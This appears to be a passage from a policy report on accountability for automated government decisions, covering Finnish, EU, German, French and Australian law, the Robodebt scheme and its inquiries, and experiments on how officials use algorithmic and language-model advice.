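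Parliament examined this exception less closely than the main Act. Its committees heard 27 expert opinions on the tax bill and more than 60 on the general one, although the tax bill allows more automation. The tax law also limits a taxpayer's chance to comment before being charged a late-filing fee of under €200, unless special circumstances make a hearing necessary. The Nordic Council of Ministers report questions whether this limit is compatible with EU data protection law.

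### Would officials hide their mistakes?

Hanne Hirvonen, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Helsinki, doubts that personal punishment makes automated decisions safer. She draws on research into accidents in aviation, railways and hospitals. Large systems usually fail because several small problems coincide rather than because one person was careless, and an organisation can only learn from these problems if people report their errors and near misses. Staff who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. Researchers found that British railway workers were reluctant to report incidents to their superiors because of a culture of blame, and others have argued that doctors won't discuss mistakes openly while doing so invites a lawsuit.

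In a tax office, naming the official responsible for a rule seems to create a real risk that past errors will go unreported. An analyst who notices that a rule she wrote three years ago has overcharged 4,000 people has good reason to report it for their sake. But because the Finnish system puts her name on the document, she might correct the rule for the future and say nothing about the past overcharges.

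There are good replies to this, and Hirvonen accepts some of them. Safety researchers recommend a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without being punished but remain liable for serious misconduct. EU aviation law already protects people who report safety problems unless they acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. Finland could keep Section 118 but reserve criminal charges for similar cases. Its exemption for petty breaches already does this in part. Clear written duties also protect officials, since a person who did the required tests can prove it.

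Prosecutions are also rare, which weakens both sides of the argument, because the threat probably silences few people and won't make many people more careful. The evidence on whether people stay silent comes from hospitals and railways, and tax officials may behave differently. Hirvonen's stronger argument is that punishing an analyst wouldn't change the deadlines and testing budget that led to the mistake. Hirvonen also asks whether the legal entity should be accountable instead of a person, but a fine on the Tax Administration would be paid from taxes and might teach its managers very little.

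### Who finds the mistakes?

To study the reform from the taxpayer's side, sociologist Terhi Esko and Riikka Koulu, the legal scholar who co-wrote the Nordic chapter, read all the statements that people and organisations submitted while the ministries were drafting the general rules. They found citizens' views conspicuously absent, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. Most contributors discussed what authorities needed and assumed that ordinary people would not understand the technology.

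Yet the system usually relies on complaints from the people who receive its decisions to uncover mistakes, and they can only complain if they realise that something is wrong. Esko and Koulu worry that people trust computers to be correct and objective, and so may be slower to challenge a tax decision made by an algorithm.

For example, in 2015 Kela's system calculated the length of a former student's studies without allowing for his compulsory military service. It sent the result straight to the Tax Administration, whose own system used it to deny him a tax deduction. Nobody had told him about Kela's calculation. He noticed the missing deduction several years later and asked for an explanation, which Kela struggled to give. Kela corrected the decision in May 2019 without mentioning what had gone wrong. Talking to officials gave him the impression that many other people's decisions contained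 the same error.

The figures on penalties also fit the worry, though they don't prove it. In 2021 the Tax Administration charged about 60,000 late fees on reports to the national income register. Between January 2021 and February 2022 it dealt with only 548 requests to cancel such a fee and granted 319 (58 per cent). People with a good case are the most likely to complain, and some of the 319 fees may have been correct but cancelled because the person had a good excuse. But when people challenge fewer than one in a hundred fees and most of those challenges succeed, it would be worth checking a random sample of the unchallenged fees.

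The best answer to Esko and Koulu is that the Act requires authorities to monitor their systems and correct errors, including errors that nobody has complained about, so quality control does not depend on citizens alone. Once someone has found a faulty rule, the authority can also search for every case in which the system used it. Kela could presumably have done this in 2019. The criticism still has force, because the people who have to search would be embarrassed by what they found, and the board that supervises them has little power.

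Notice to the public can also be too perfunctory to help anyone work out whether a particular decision is wrong. *Automated decision-making*, a page on the state's business information service, YTJ, says in two sentences that the Tax Administration may decide readers' tax matters partly or completely by automation. The link for further details leads to pages in Finnish and Swedish.

### Where other legal systems draw the line

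Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, helped start the Finnish debate. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for certain contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Tax authorities need the last exception, so Finland had to legislate in any case.

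Governments disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or merely lets people object to them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition in principle. The court also held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The exception for decisions authorised by law would remain, so Finland's Act would serve the same purpose. Britain kept a copy of the article after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further than the Commission's proposal. It generally permits automated decisions with safeguards and keeps the stricter rule for sensitive data.

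Germany's rule is the closest to Finland's. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the law leaves no discretion or room for assessment. German lawmakers therefore have to authorise automation separately in each field, whereas Finnish authorities have a general permission. Germany has separate rules for tax, which include a useful safeguard. A taxpayer who writes an explanation in a designated box on the tax return gives the authority a reason to have an official handle the case. German taxpayers therefore have some influence over whether a person looks at their case before the decision, while Finnish taxpayers have to wait until afterwards.

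France's Constitutional Council drew the line at machines that change their own rules. In June 2018 it upheld a law allowing automated administrative decisions, provided that:

- the authority tells people that it used an algorithm and explains how it works if they ask;
- people can appeal, and a court can demand the details;
- the algorithm does not use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

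The Council added that the authority must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it reached a decision. An algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. This excludes the self-altering machines that Matthias wrote about. It seems to allow a model that officials train once, test and then leave unchanged, if they can explain it, but Finland's Act would exclude that model too.

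In Australia, the courts have considered whether a computer's output counts as a decision. In 2014 a tax officer entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter stated that the tax office would accept about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the office then demanded more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it.

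In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court agreed with the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express it, and the officer had not considered the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to reflect how governments now work, and that an authority should not be able to disown a letter because a machine had composed it.

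The majority's requirement, which may look like a protection against automation, harmed the citizen in this case because he had relied on what the tax office sent him. It could also leave people with nothing to challenge if courts can review only decisions and the authority says it never made one. Several Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the official in charge. Finland's Constitutional Law Committee had rejected a very similar approach as artificial.

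## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the failure of oversight

In Finland, it was hard to find a person who could answer for an automated decision. In Australia, ministers, department heads, an ombudsman and a tribunal had clear responsibilities for the Robodebt scheme, but the government still took more than four years to stop demanding money that people often did not owe. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits under the name Centrelink, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and treated a difference as a sign of overpayment.

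Robodebt followed fixed rules and used no AI. Anyone could have checked its main rule on paper, and government lawyers found the fault in that rule before the scheme began.

### Debts from an average

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for the year, or for whatever period the employer reported. The program divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

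Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. She reports all this correctly, and her employer tells the tax office it paid her A$26,000 that year. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
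|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

The program attributes A$1,000 of income to her in each fortnight when she earned nothing, so it calculates that she was due only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50. Although she owes nothing, it calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, which a 10 per cent penalty raises to A$6,435.

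Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to name the financial year. Averaging is especially unreliable for casual work, which many people on benefits do. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, cites official figures from 2014 showing that pay varied between pay periods for about 53 per cent of casual workers. He also quotes a former student who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a study benefit for the other six, which is almost exactly the invented case.

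Some people had been overpaid, because irregular earnings are hard to report correctly. Averaging could still get the amount wrong for them.

### Taking the checks out

The Department of Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but officials treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they chose about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

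A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, later examined how this changed. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, wrote an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Under Robodebt, the process worked roughly like this:

1. The program found a discrepancy and sent the person a letter asking them to explain it online.
2. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's total or failed to disprove it, the program averaged the total.
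3. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the program raised a debt.
4. DHS took the money from the person's current benefit or tax refund, or sent in debt collectors.

This moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient. People had to find payslips up to five years old, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Confirming an accurate annual total could create a false debt because the program would average it, and nobody warned people of this.

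DHS staff also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected most people to receive a debt by default. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

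The government wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that would have taken officers more than 43 years. Robodebt was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that its budget package would save over five years, and the savings depended on officials doing very little of the checking.

### What the lawyers told the government

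A second department, Social Services (DSS), was in charge of welfare policy and law. It asked its own lawyers about averaging in late 2014. Over the next five years, government officials received at least five legal opinions:

| Date | Who advised | Their view of averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers | It might not be consistent with the law | Warned the minister, but not cabinet |
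| Early 2017 | A DSS lawyer | DHS could use it "as a last resort" | Used the advice to defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a private law firm | The law did not permit it | Left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor | It could not prove the debt in one court case | Reduced that debt to zero and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | It could not prove a debt without further evidence | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

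The legal magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence DSS passed its 2014 advice to DHS at the time. But DHS knew by February 2015 that DSS thought the law would have to change, because DHS said so in its own briefing to the social services minister, Scott Morrison. On 20 February Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal along with the necessary legislation.

By 3 March the draft cabinet proposal no longer mentioned the legal problem. It said no new legislation was needed, left out averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget. Holmes thought nobody closely involved could have believed the plan had really changed in those few weeks, since the number of cases was the same and the expected savings almost the same.

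An honest proposal would have required a bill to change, retrospectively, the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. Holmes was certain that such a bill would have met opposition. Officials left averaging out of the proposal and so avoided the debate in which elected representatives would have been most likely to stop the scheme.

### Asking for an explanation

In Bovens's terms, accountability for Robodebt failed at the first step, explaining the decision. The debt notices did not show how the program had calculated the debt, so recipients could not tell whether the calculation was wrong.

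In May 2016 Centrelink phoned Rhys Cauzzo, who had worked as a casual florist while receiving benefits in 2010 and 2011, to ask about his earnings in those years. It then sent him debt notices for A$28,000. His mother, Jennifer Miller, flew to Melbourne and went with him to a Centrelink office, but the staff would not tell them how the department had calculated the debt, according to Now To Love's *A fraudulent $28,000 debt cost Jenny's son his life*. Debt collectors called and texted him, sometimes five times a day. He took his own life in January 2017, aged 28. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the Royal Commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

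Miller went to the press. By then DHS had expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Reports of wrong debts filled newspapers and social media in December 2016 and January 2017. The country's main welfare organisation wrote to the human services minister to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. DHS paused the system in January to make improvements, but ministers continued to defend it. In *Robodebt*, the public administration scholar Don Moynihan quotes the minister, Alan Tudge, telling television viewers, "We will find you, we will track you down". Tudge added that they might end up in prison.

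Journalists made the fault public within four months of the full launch, but they could not make the government produce its legal advice. That was the job of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

### Questions, and misleading answers

The ombudsman began an investigation in early 2017 and asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS gave him the new opinion supporting averaging and withheld the one from 2014. When he asked again, senior officials handed over the 2014 advice and said the two opinions differed because DHS had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax office's figures. This was false, because the plan had always included that option.

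The ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme had technical problems but followed the law. DHS employees had contributed a good deal to his report. Ministers then used it to answer criticism from opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee. At that point the government was probably better off than if nobody had investigated, because it could cite an independent finding that averaging was legal.

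Officials misled the ombudsman, but he also had two contradictory legal opinions. Holmes found the department's explanation unconvincing. The ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, and DHS persuaded him to leave it out of his next report. An investigator who depends on a department for information needs to be able to tell when its answer makes no sense.

### Judgements that DHS could ignore

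Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge a debt, understood the problem much better. Several cancelled debts because an average could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. DHS followed the tribunal's instructions in these cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn about them.

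DHS could have appealed and settled the legal question, but it avoided a ruling, even though the law required the head of DSS to take account of the tribunal's decisions. In mid-2018 it finally referred one of these decisions to DSS. The tribunal member had relied on an article by the law professor Terry Carney, a former member of the tribunal. The decision and the article together led DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice should have ended the scheme that August, but averaging continued for another 15 months.

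Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. But the case led government lawyers to consult the Solicitor-General, whose advice made the second case, *Amato*, very hard to defend. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. Eight days later it settled *Amato*, accepting a declaration that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

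Litigation succeeded where the tribunal had failed because a public Federal Court ruling would have undermined every similar debt. Recipients also started a class action on the day of the announcement, and DHS could not end hundreds of thousands of claims by quietly cancelling one debt. But litigation depended on someone being willing to sue the government over a debt that most people would have found cheaper to pay.

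### What the government repaid

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, including A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people.

The class action settlement of November 2020 added A$112 million in compensation. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Legal and administrative costs could bring that to A$548.5 million. The total that newspapers usually give, A$2.4 billion, appears to be the sum of the A$1.751 billion and the two settlements, so about A$1 billion of it is money that the government demanded but never collected.

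Taxpayers funded the compensation, so it made up for some of the harm without penalising anyone responsible.

### Consequences for individuals

The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after the governing coalition lost an election. The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs had already called for one in *Accountability and justice*. We can't tell how many voters cared about Robodebt, but the change of government meant that the inquiry was commissioned by people who had not run the scheme. Commissioner Holmes heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. In her July 2023 report, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

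She also wrote a sealed chapter referring individuals to other bodies, including six to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 not to investigate them. After complaints, the inspector who supervises the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and ruled in February 2025 that an investigation was in the public interest.

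The result, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), came out in March 2026. It names two officials as having engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017.

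The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Holmes had judged Morrison more harshly because the February briefing had warned him that the law would have to change.

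The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key statements that witnesses had made during its investigation were inadmissible in criminal courts, and it thought the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The power to compel testimony helps a commission find out what happened, but the rules that protect those witnesses can make it harder to punish them afterwards. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account to the scheme in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026)).

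Public naming may deter officials who care about their reputations, but it came nine years after Wilson misled the ombudsman and eleven years after Withnell misled his colleagues. Nobody has faced criminal charges over the scheme.

### The reform that has not arrived

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the ways officials hid the legal problem. It recommended that cabinet proposals state whether the law has to change and include any legal advice on the point, that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions on benefits, and that departments have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the changes to the budget process and to how departments respond to the ombudsman.

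Two recommendations concern automation in general. The first is that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, departments would tell people in plain language that they use such decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. The second is that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit these systems.

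Publishing the rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt. Welfare lawyers could have seen the averaging formula in 2015 and compared it with the statute, instead of working it out from their clients' debts. A complaints procedure alone would have helped much less, because the tribunal already offered one and DHS ignored its decisions.

The government consulted the public on automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it assigned the attorney-general to lead work on a framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. It would require departments to tell people about automated decisions and to let officials override them. The ombudsman would keep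 a public register of the systems. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) cites a finding that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions and only four said so on their websites.

The government was unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it was preparing its own. By 5 November it had not said when it would release a draft, and the House of Representatives was still considering Chaney's bill, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), from the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức. More than three years after the Royal Commission's report, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions. A good law would also have to settle whether a computer's output counts as a decision that people can challenge, which the *Pintarich* case left in doubt.

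Meanwhile, automation has spread. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and his colleague Sarah Sacher warned in June that a bill on disability support would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards. They wanted the bill to specify which decisions were safe to automate (Santow and Sacher, 2026). Their concern seems reasonable, because assessing a person's need for care usually requires more judgement than calculating their fortnightly pay.

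Carney thinks the reforms so far have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct a wrong decision but have done little to prevent another large-scale failure. He has an interest in the argument because he has criticised Robodebt since its early years, but his distinction fits what happened. Individuals could already win their cases in 2017, but those wins did not stop the scheme.

### Would a human decision-maker have stopped it?

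One popular lesson from Robodebt is that a person should have made the decisions. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Royal Commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The old system gives this some support, since an officer who phoned the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

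But in 2015 DHS had already run a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases and still used the tax data to raise debts when people did not respond. Cauzzo received his first notices two months before the limited release of the online system, so staff presumably handled his case too. When the online system later failed to cope, DHS brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries but kept raising averaged debts until November 2019. An officer instructed to divide A$26,000 by 26 would calculate the same false debt as the program.

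The old officers prevented harm because they had to look for evidence before raising a debt and had the power to get it from employers. Programmers could have made Robodebt wait until an employer had supplied the pay for each fortnight before it raised any debt. That would have eliminated most of the savings, which is presumably why nobody did it. The machine could easily do the arithmetic, but people misjudged, or chose to ignore, whether the law allowed them to use the answer. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, is therefore only partly right to blame people for misjudging what the machine could do.

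Human decision-makers would also have limited the harm because they work slowly. At the scheme's peak, DHS sent as many letters in a week as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. A faulty instruction to those officers would have harmed far fewer people before the tribunal or a newspaper noticed it. Some officers might also have refused to follow it, although most of the senior officials who knew about the legal advice went along with the scheme.

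Involving a person in an automated decision is not much use unless that person has the power to change the result. Australia now uses a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care an older person receives. An assessor visits or speaks to the applicant. But a November 2026 report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, found that the tool often underestimated people's needs and that assessors were not allowed to correct it.

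## Experiments on officials who work with machine advice

Governments that respond to public distrust by keeping a human in charge usually promise that an official can reject the system's advice. Whether this protects anyone depends on how officials respond to the advice, which researchers have studied among police officers, judges, benefit staff and child welfare workers. Australia's aged care assessors are not allowed to correct their tool, so their work can't show how well officials would use that power.

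An official who receives machine advice can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following the advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means ignoring advice that would have improved the decision, often after seeing the system make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, think the type of task helps determine which failure is more likely. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle check the answer, such as flying a plane or diagnosing an illness, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where everyone makes mistakes, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Public offices do both kinds of work. A benefit office, for example, may check a bank balance and also estimate the risk of fraud.

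### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 right. An official then reviews every decision and can change any of them. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 5 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90.5% |
| Sceptical | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 78.0% |
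| Discerning | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 94.2% |

The sceptical and discerning reviewers catch the same number of errors, but the sceptical one leaves the office worse off than if nobody had reviewed anything. In general, if the system is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share f of its right answers:

final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf. With p at 0.9, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. With p at 0.99, that ratio must exceed 99, so a more accurate system is harder to improve by review. The discerning reviewer would reduce that system's accuracy from 99 to 97.6 per cent.

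Total accuracy counts all errors as equal, which an agency might not want to do. Wrongly refusing someone's rent money usually does more harm than wrongly paying it, so a reviewer who corrects many wrongful refusals could be worth having even if total accuracy falls.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands treat advice in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it doesn't show whether people trusted both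 sources too much.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The prejudice therefore did not originate with the algorithm, and human review would not have removed it.

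The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Officials may also have guessed what the survey was testing, because it was about an ethnic minority. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from members of the public making hypothetical decisions.

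Some evidence also comes from real courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Dutch police and the escape route

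Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers on a task from police work. The officers read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and were asked where they would go to cut off the suspects. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which location officers would expect to be right. For example, cash machine robbers usually flee by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected location and whether it explained its advice.

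Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Across 294 completed scenarios, they trusted advice that contradicted their professional judgement about 0.4 points less than advice that agreed with it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that officers were prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports existing beliefs, rather than automation bias.

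The effect is modest, since officers still rated their trust in contrary advice at nearly 4.9 on average, above the middle of the scale. Trust was also only loosely related to whether they followed a recommendation. Each extra point of trust raised the odds by about 27 per cent, so a gap of 0.4 points would change them by only about 10 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence about officers' trust than about their behaviour.

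The experiment also cannot show whether the officers were right to trust their own judgement, because neither location was the correct answer. Selten and colleagues see a benefit if officers correct a faulty system and a risk if they resist a fair one. Both seem likely. An officer who believes a certain neighbourhood produces most of the crime will be convinced by a system biased against that neighbourhood and think an unbiased one naive.

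About 400 officers received the survey, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also answered without colleagues present or a suspect escaping.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home later and how likely someone is to report the child again. The worker sees the higher of the two estimates as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

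The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into the model, often by recording zero where a family had a history of contact with public services. Some workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. No ethics board would have let researchers mislead child welfare workers on purpose, but De-Arteaga and her colleagues could study what had happened through the county's records. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, leaving out cases in which the worker had no choice.

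The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have required workers to get a supervisor's approval before dropping the case, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also seem to have noticed many of the errors, particularly when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. So the hotline workers had probably seen a real risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

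Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool marked as requiring approval to drop, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake, which suggests they recognised some of the mistakes. But 57 per cent is almost as high as the share of truly high-scoring families that workers had investigated before the tool existed, so the false warnings may still have led them to investigate many families unnecessarily.

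The main advantage of this evidence over a survey is that it comes from real decisions, but the faulty scores were not assigned at random, which is its main weakness. The "correct" score was also only a prediction, so workers who agreed with it could still be wrong. Conditions favoured the workers, who could look up the raw data that the model had processed incorrectly and had learned the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and her colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, which matters more each year as experienced staff leave.

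Later work in the same county gives another reason to keep people involved. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm alone. The workers reduced it to 9 per cent, though their effect on accuracy was less clear.

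### Judges who overrule the score

American bail judges have a worse record than the Allegheny workers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found that when judges overruled a risk score, 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges did better. The comparison counts only misconduct before trial, but a judge may also care about a defendant's job or children.

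*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering about 1,900 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), would have made them less accurate.

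These results show that an agency cannot assume its own reviewers resemble Allegheny's. They do not show whether judges in general are better or worse than algorithms, because the courts used different tools and the researchers measured different things. Angelova's result also suggests that there may be a few very good reviewers among many poor ones, which average figures would not show. A benefit office could identify the good reviewers and send them the difficult cases. Courts could hardly do that, because they are not supposed to assign judges to defendants according to how well the judges predict.

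### Language models in the benefit office

Most of these systems produce a score, but a language model can draft questions, summarise a file or propose a decision in fluent prose. This gives an official more to check, and may also make checking seem less necessary.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far of a language model in a benefit office, carried out with Colorado's labour department on unemployment claims. Officials there often have to find out why someone left a job, because a person who was laid off can usually claim and a person who simply quit often cannot. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, the official writes follow-up questions to both. Many officials keep their own lists of old questions to copy and edit.

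The researchers trained a language model on past claims to suggest topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift, and then to draft questions on the topics the official chose. The official could edit, delete or add questions.

A randomised trial on real past cases compared questions written by the model alone, by officials using the model and by officials without it. The department's quality reviewers judged the results. The questions were much better than those in the historical files, and officials rated the system highly. Most agencies would have bought it on those two measures. But officials using the model did no better and worked no faster than those without it. The model may have made different officials' work more alike, which would benefit claimants whose result now depends on who handles the file.

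It is not clear why the unaided officials in the trial did so much better than the historical files. They may have taken more care because they knew someone would grade their questions. If so, some of the apparent benefit of AI in other offices may come from the attention a new project gets, and only a comparison group would reveal this. The trial also left the decision to people, so it provides little evidence about whether officials would notice if a language model proposed the wrong outcome.

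Explanations are the usual proposal for helping them do so, but recent evidence is discouraging. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested how retired police officers and members of the public responded to a predictive policing system with explanations in text, pictures or both. Text and pictures together made the retired officers trust the system more, but their decisions did not improve. An explanation that increases trust without improving judgement could make automation bias worse.

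Changing when the advice appears may work better. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who always received advice often failed to recognise when it would have helped them most. Participants predicted more accurately when the system gave advice only if its assessment was likely to be better than theirs. But they were not officials, and the experiment also raised a concern that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice may adopt its biases.

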